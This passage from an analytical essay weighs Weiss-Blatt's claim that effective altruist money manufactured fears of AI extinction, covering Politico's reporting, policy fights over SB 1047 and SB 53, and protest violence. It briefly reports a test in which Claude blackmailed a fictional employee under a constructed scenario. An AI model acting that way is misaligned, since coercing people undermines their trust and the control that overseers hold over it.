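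Politico's Washington investigation contains the best evidence that Open Philanthropy's money bought access. It found that the grant-maker was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to make companies get a licence before building advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

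Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and more than $15 million that year to the think tank RAND. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a licensing proposal to several policy people. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

Critics told Politico that all this would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other present harms. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also thought that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. It had given OpenAI a grant, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and a senior Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight,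 a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

The people Politico named responded to most of this. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it took no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. He argued that licensing would burden the big companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. RAND said that its funders could not influence its conclusions and that Alstott had wanted secrecy because his draft was unfinished. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that described the fellowship as open to people who shared the funder's concern about catastrophic risks, but also said applicants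 didn't have to hold any particular worldview.

Politico is convincing about access and less so about influence. Its reporters had photographs of two fellows inside a closed Senate forum on AI, but these don't show whether the fellows changed anyone's mind. Senator Mitt Romney did say that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". That is direct evidence of persuasion, but witnesses at a public hearing are there to persuade senators. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers said that the network was skewing discussion of AI safety, and one blamed repetition. Supporters and critics also agreed that Congress accepts the help it is offered because it employs too few people who understand technology.

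The essay also points to reporting on Rishi Sunak's AI agenda in London. The Washington investigation says that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's effort to regulate advanced AI, but the sentence names none of them. The agenda of the British summit is more concrete evidence of their influence, since three of its four discussions were on matters close to existential risk. However, officials may already have had that concern and sought out advisers who shared it.

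AI companies also spend money on politics. AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, an appeal from AI safety campaigners, says the industry has put hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The campaigners have an obvious interest in giving a large number. If theirs is roughly right, the industry's election money alone is of the same order as the half billion dollars that the essay says effective altruist funders gave over about ten years. That half billion also paid for research. An explanation of AI policy based on money has to account for both sides' funding.

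### "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used Weiss-Blatt's research to make a much bigger claim. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a billion-dollar campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

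According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She puts the total at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor, and concludes that the movement is "a top down one" rather than grassroots.

Open Philanthropy told Fortune that AI could greatly speed up science and economic growth but also carried "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. It said its grants supported nonpartisan work on managing those risks. Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggested. He said people mostly worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the fears the billionaires talk about. He joked that the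 supposed cult saved 50,000 lives a year, and added that wealthy people's belief in a risk "isn't an argument against it".

Adelstein's point about jobs and cheating is the most damaging to Sacks. If a campaign about extinction had caused the public's distrust, extinction should be near the top of people's worries, but the British and American surveys put it well down the list. The comparison with China proves little, since the two countries differ in politics, press and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people see a new technology. Sacks also went further than his source. Weiss-Blatt's map is evidence that a few donors built up a field of organisations, but it doesn't measure how those organisations affected public opinion.

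### The bait-and-switch charge

Weiss-Blatt made her harshest accusation against effective altruism in April 2024, in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. She argues that the movement used global poverty to attract donors and recruits it meant to steer towards AI risk, and that its founders planned this deception "from day one".

Weiss-Blatt's evidence is mostly what effective altruists and their allies wrote to one another on public forums. In 2011, a high-school student remarked that a careers group in the movement always seemed to talk about lives saved. Someone using the name "utilitymonster", whom she identifies as an influential figure in the movement, replied that the group was right to do so in public and to "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it drew people into "the actual plot".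 Alexander, who later defended the movement with his count of lives saved, agreed in 2015 that its members should be "kind of quiet" about AI risk in public. Some insiders disliked the result, including Sam Hilton, a former community organiser, who felt that his careers adviser had a hidden agenda to push him into AI work.

Weiss-Blatt also relies on research by Mollie Gleiberman at the University of Antwerp. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) presents early findings from a larger study of the gap between the movement's public image and its priorities. In her account, newcomers hear about poverty while the core of the movement works on existential risk.

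There was a real gap between the causes effective altruism promoted to the public and the priorities of its most committed members. When Pablo (2023) reposted Alexander's defence on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called elifland wrote that surveys suggested most leaders and highly engaged members ranked long-term and catastrophic risks first. But the gap could have arisen without a plan to deceive anyone. The principle "do the most good" can lead to malaria nets or to AI research, depending on what someone believes about the future, and some people change their minds. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, described changing his own mind this way in 2012, in a post that Weiss-Blatt quotes as evidence of a deliberate scheme. A reader objected in the comments that she made the movement look "more unified than it actually is". Neither Yudkowsky nor Alexander was among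 the founders she lists, and by 2016 the careers group 80,000 Hours was openly naming AI as the world's most pressing problem. The malaria charities also received the money, which counts against the claim that they were bait.

The quotations support a narrower charge, that some influential people played down what they cared about most because they thought it would put others off. That was misleading, and donors who felt deceived had reason to. But this concealment is hard to reconcile with the essay's account of the money, because people who hid a belief because it was bad for recruitment and fundraising had probably not adopted it for the grants. Yudkowsky had worked on the problem since 2001, and the forum posts about keeping quiet began in 2011, five years before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority.

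## Did the backlash it predicted come?

Few people have responded to the essay, and most of the argument about it took place in the comments on Techdirt. One reader there thanked Weiss-Blatt for exposing the movement, and another called AI risk "a good grift". A third remembered 2023 mainly for fears about jobs, because Hollywood studios had tried to get actors to sign away their likenesses.

The reader who complained that the site mocked doomers without giving their arguments then searched its articles on AI and found none that set out the case for existential risk and explained step by step why it was wrong. They argued that anyone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can be sure of losing without knowing how he will win, and that the same would be true of people facing a more intelligent machine. This assumes that the machine would oppose us, which is the point in dispute. Another reader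 replied that language models only calculate which words belong together, and that the real harm came from things like automated loan refusals. Their short exchange addresses the size of the danger more directly than the essay does.

No prominent AI safety advocate seems to have published a rebuttal of the essay. Weiss-Blatt's wider work got more attention. Andrew Keen, host of the podcast Keen On America, discussed her claim of an orchestrated "Panic Campaign" with Keith Teare, who had devoted an issue of his newsletter to it. Teare took the claim seriously. Keen was doubtful, but after Weiss-Blatt joined them he admitted that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd".

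### From essay to policy paper

The essay reached policymakers through *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a May 2024 paper by Weiss-Blatt and colleagues. The paper repeats the essay's account of the year from Lemoine to the TIME cover, often word for word, and adds material on companies' motives, opinion polls and legislation.

The paper also quietly corrects some of the essay's faults. It says that Musk was the Future of Life Institute's main funder only until 2021, when Buterin's gift arrived, and it drops the claim that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety over 90% of its money. It now includes Hinton and Bengio, describing them as pioneers who "escalated their rhetoric" after the two letters. But two of the three Hinton quotations date from early May 2023, weeks before the CAIS statement.

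Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors list four signs of technopanic in a piece of writing. The writing uses quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times. It keeps alluding to films such as *The Terminator*, then sympathises with violence or uprisings. It calls for sweeping controls, such as surveillance of research. And it ignores the costs of what it proposes. This list is fairer than the seven-point checklist of April 2023, because it applies to texts instead of people and doesn't make lack of evidence part of the definition.

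Still, most of the signs describe how a warning sounds, and a correct warning can sound the same. In the paper's own historical example, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that human life would end before the century was over unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. He was wrong that only a world government could prevent it, but that doesn't mean the danger was small. The paper says the world managed nuclear weapons in a "voluntary" way, but that leaves out decades of treaties and inspections.

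Weiss-Blatt concedes that "algorithmic systems can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI argue calmly. She asks journalists to explain how the systems work, avoid exaggeration in both directions and quote a wider range of researchers, and she asks readers to question the motives of anyone who makes sweeping predictions with total certainty. She says lawmakers should base policy on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones". Her best support for this rule is nuclear power, where fear of the bomb held back a source of cheap energy and, in her view, caused more deaths than it prevented. Precaution can kill people, but a government that acts only on harms that have already happened cannot prevent a disaster that could happen only once.

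The essay's evidence that the panic changed public opinion is weaker than it looks. In Monmouth University polls, the share of Americans who were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. But Monmouth published the second result on 15 February 2023, a day before Roose's column and five weeks before the pause letter, so most of the events in the essay came too late to explain the rise.

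### The backlash of 2024

The essay's prediction was vague because Weiss-Blatt never said what would count as a backlash or a reckoning. In December 2024, she wrote in her sequel on Techdirt that the panic had "reached a peak and then fell down". One reader disagreed, replying that "if anything, it's higher than it was."

Her first example was the European Union's AI Act. Gabriele Mazzini, its lead author, had said the regulatory bar was perhaps too high and some companies might not have enough legal certainty to go ahead. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had reported that regulation made it hard for young technology companies to grow. She also quoted Sam Altman on the difficulty of launching OpenAI's video generator in Europe, though she notes in a footnote that he was probably also talking about privacy and competition law.

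None of these people was rejecting the idea that AI could cause extinction. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and most of it concerns the use of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. AI safety advocates did influence its coverage of general-purpose systems, which Tegmark had pressed for. Europe has since retreated, but mainly on other parts of the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028.

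California's SB 1047 is a better example, because groups worried about extinction had backed it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and made them liable if they failed. Academics and start-ups formed a coalition against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Weiss-Blatt reports, correctly but incompletely, that he wanted workable rules based on evidence. In his veto message, Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The veto was a real defeat for the movement, but it was not much of a judgment on the movement's fears.

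The sequel's strongest argument is about proposals to restrict AI models according to the number of calculations used to train them. The Center for AI Safety had wanted to ban open-source models above 10^23 calculations, a limit that Meta's Llama 2 exceeded. Other groups suggested 10^25, which tens of models had passed by late 2025. Weiss-Blatt quotes the investor Krishnan Rohit, who said the dangerous level is "always just a bit higher than where we are today". She exaggerates when she says all these proposals predicted doom above their limits, since a limit can also mark the point where a government should start checking models. But anyone who keeps proposing limits that the industry passes without disaster should lose some credibility about where to set the next one.

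Federal policy then moved toward her position. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force advised Congress not to burden developers without "clear, demonstrable risk". President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By November 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks was using her research against the movement. If the prediction was that AI safety advocates would lose influence over the federal government, it came true about a year late.

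### New laws and warnings from inside

The backlash did not stop the states from legislating. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the Californian law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

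These laws are much milder than a moratorium or a licence, so the critics of SB 1047 got some of what they wanted. But SB 53 requires companies to address catastrophic risks, including a model escaping its developer's control. Legislators would probably not have written such fears into law if they had come to see them as a cult's fantasy.

Even the federal government changed course. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. This shows that the mood of early 2025 settled little, but it is poor evidence that extinction fears had prevailed, because export controls are a national security tool and the administration's own order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

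In the speech *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), published on the Prime Minister's Office site, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants international principles before a British law, so his commitment has not placed much of a burden on anyone yet.

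The warnings hardest to fit into Weiss-Blatt's account came from the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, a group of AI workers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, a more modest request than a pause. It had 1,134 signatures that day, all from people who worked for companies building the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A day later it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

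Pachocki wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

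The essay attributes extinction fears to outside donors' grants to campaigners. But OpenAI's chief scientist doesn't need a grant from Open Philanthropy, and Google and Meta can pay their researchers from advertising revenue. Donors may have helped spread the idea, but they can't be the main reason people with such jobs hold it.

Weiss-Blatt can reply with her older argument that fear is good marketing, which the 2024 paper calls "AI Panic Marketing". The paper adds that a company that markets itself this way also presents itself as the one that can control the danger. The companies' conduct gives this some support. When SB 1047 was close to becoming law, OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic gave it only cautious support after winning amendments. Asking for limits on everyone also carries little risk for a company that is ahead.

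Marketing is a better explanation for a chief executive's interviews than for a thousand employees, many of them unknown to the public, asking for a way to slow down the work they are paid to do. It doesn't explain resignations either. The researcher Jacob Coxon, for example, announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic. A company can also profit from a fear that its staff sincerely hold.

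Outside donors and insiders are hard to separate at Anthropic. Holly Elmore, an opponent of Weiss-Blatt who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, made this point in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, where she told the podcaster Liron Shapira that the company "took over EA". Amodei was an early signer of an effective altruist giving pledge. His sister Daniela, another founder, is married to Holden Karnofsky, the first chief executive of Open Philanthropy, who now also works at Anthropic. A signature from someone at Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence of independent judgement than one from someone at Meta.

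### *The AI Doc*

In April 2026 Weiss-Blatt returned to the press criticism she had started with, in a review of *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. In this documentary the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks AI experts whether he should be afraid. Weiss-Blatt accused the film of false balance, which means presenting two views as equals when the evidence strongly favours one. Her example was the film's use of Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, alongside Yudkowsky, whom she called "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Yudkowsky did write one, but her 2024 paper also called him one of the founders of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want.

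The review is better on particular claims. In the film, a researcher says that Anthropic's model Claude learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. Weiss-Blatt objects that the experimenters tried hundreds of prompts and built the scenario to produce that result. She is right that the behavior wasn't spontaneous, though a test under pressure can still show what a model is capable of. She also disputes a line that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI, because laws on consumer protection, discrimination and privacy already apply to AI. The line is about permission to build the systems, which those laws don't cover. But SB 53 was in force by then, which made the line harder to defend.

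She also documents a direct link between an advocate and a piece of media, which the essay lacked. The film's producers said that Tristan Harris approached them after ChatGPT appeared, and that they chose AI as their next subject after watching "The AI Dilemma". Harris's Center for Humane Technology had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people working on existential risk. In the 2024 sequel, she had found Open Philanthropy grants to two YouTube channels, $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to Rational Animations. Kurzgesagt covers many subjects, so much of its grant money may have had nothing to do with AI, but these are still better examples of donors and advocates shaping media than anything in her account of 2023.

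### Does the rhetoric lead to violence?

Weiss-Blatt's newest charge is that talk of extinction radicalises people. Her 2024 sequel warned that some believers were toying with the idea of killing AI developers. The same month, she asked on Twitter whether a small protest group called Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber".

Weiss-Blatt could later point to a case from November 2025, when Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, allegedly assaulted a member who had refused him access to the group's money. Kirchner also renounced non-violence. The group expelled him and told the police. He then vanished on the morning of a court hearing, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that he had threatened to murder people there. In a December article, Weiss-Blatt collected earlier statements from the group. In one, its other leading organiser, Guido Reichstadter,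 said that many AI developers would have "a bullet put through their head" if people treated them in proportion to the danger they posed. She argues that someone who expects a company to kill everyone on Earth can justify almost anything to stop it.

Her article also notes that Stop AI had none of the usual donors. It had four full-time members and some volunteers, and described itself as poor. This fits poorly with her description of the movement as "top down", because the group she considers most dangerous was close to grassroots. She could answer that funded writers like Yudkowsky supplied the ideas and volunteers took them to extremes. That is plausible, but it would make her case depend less on the money and more on the ideas.

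The Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's home followed in April 2026. According to The Decoder (2026), Weiss-Blatt identified the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, as a user called "Butlerian Jihadist" on PauseAI's Discord server. The name echoes the "Butlerian Jihad" that Cuenco called for in 2023. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) blamed "the AI doomers" as a group. Fortune (2026) reported that others blamed the press or Altman himself for stoking fear.

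Believing that the world is about to end can help push an unstable person towards violence, so campaigners have reason to choose their words carefully. One advocate told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community, but accepted that people can misread such arguments "as justification for extreme action". But the two men are a tiny share of the people who think AI could cause extinction, so the belief alone predicts very little. Weiss-Blatt calls the rhetoric "misleading" as well as dangerous. The violence is evidence that it is dangerous, but not that the belief behind it is false.

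Elmore told Shapira that Weiss-Blatt had blamed PauseAI's rhetoric for the attack before knowing of any link to the suspect. Elmore said she received frightening comments afterwards. She argued that if warnings about AI can inspire violence against its developers, then by the same reasoning, falsely accusing a campaigner of inspiring violence can endanger that campaigner. She added that the suspect had used a public server run by PauseAI's global organisation, not by her own organisation, and had never completed the steps to join.

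Elmore was less convincing about what he wrote there. She remembered nothing violent, only something like "This is the end". But The Decoder quotes him as writing, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and a moderator responded by warning him that calls for violence would get him banned.
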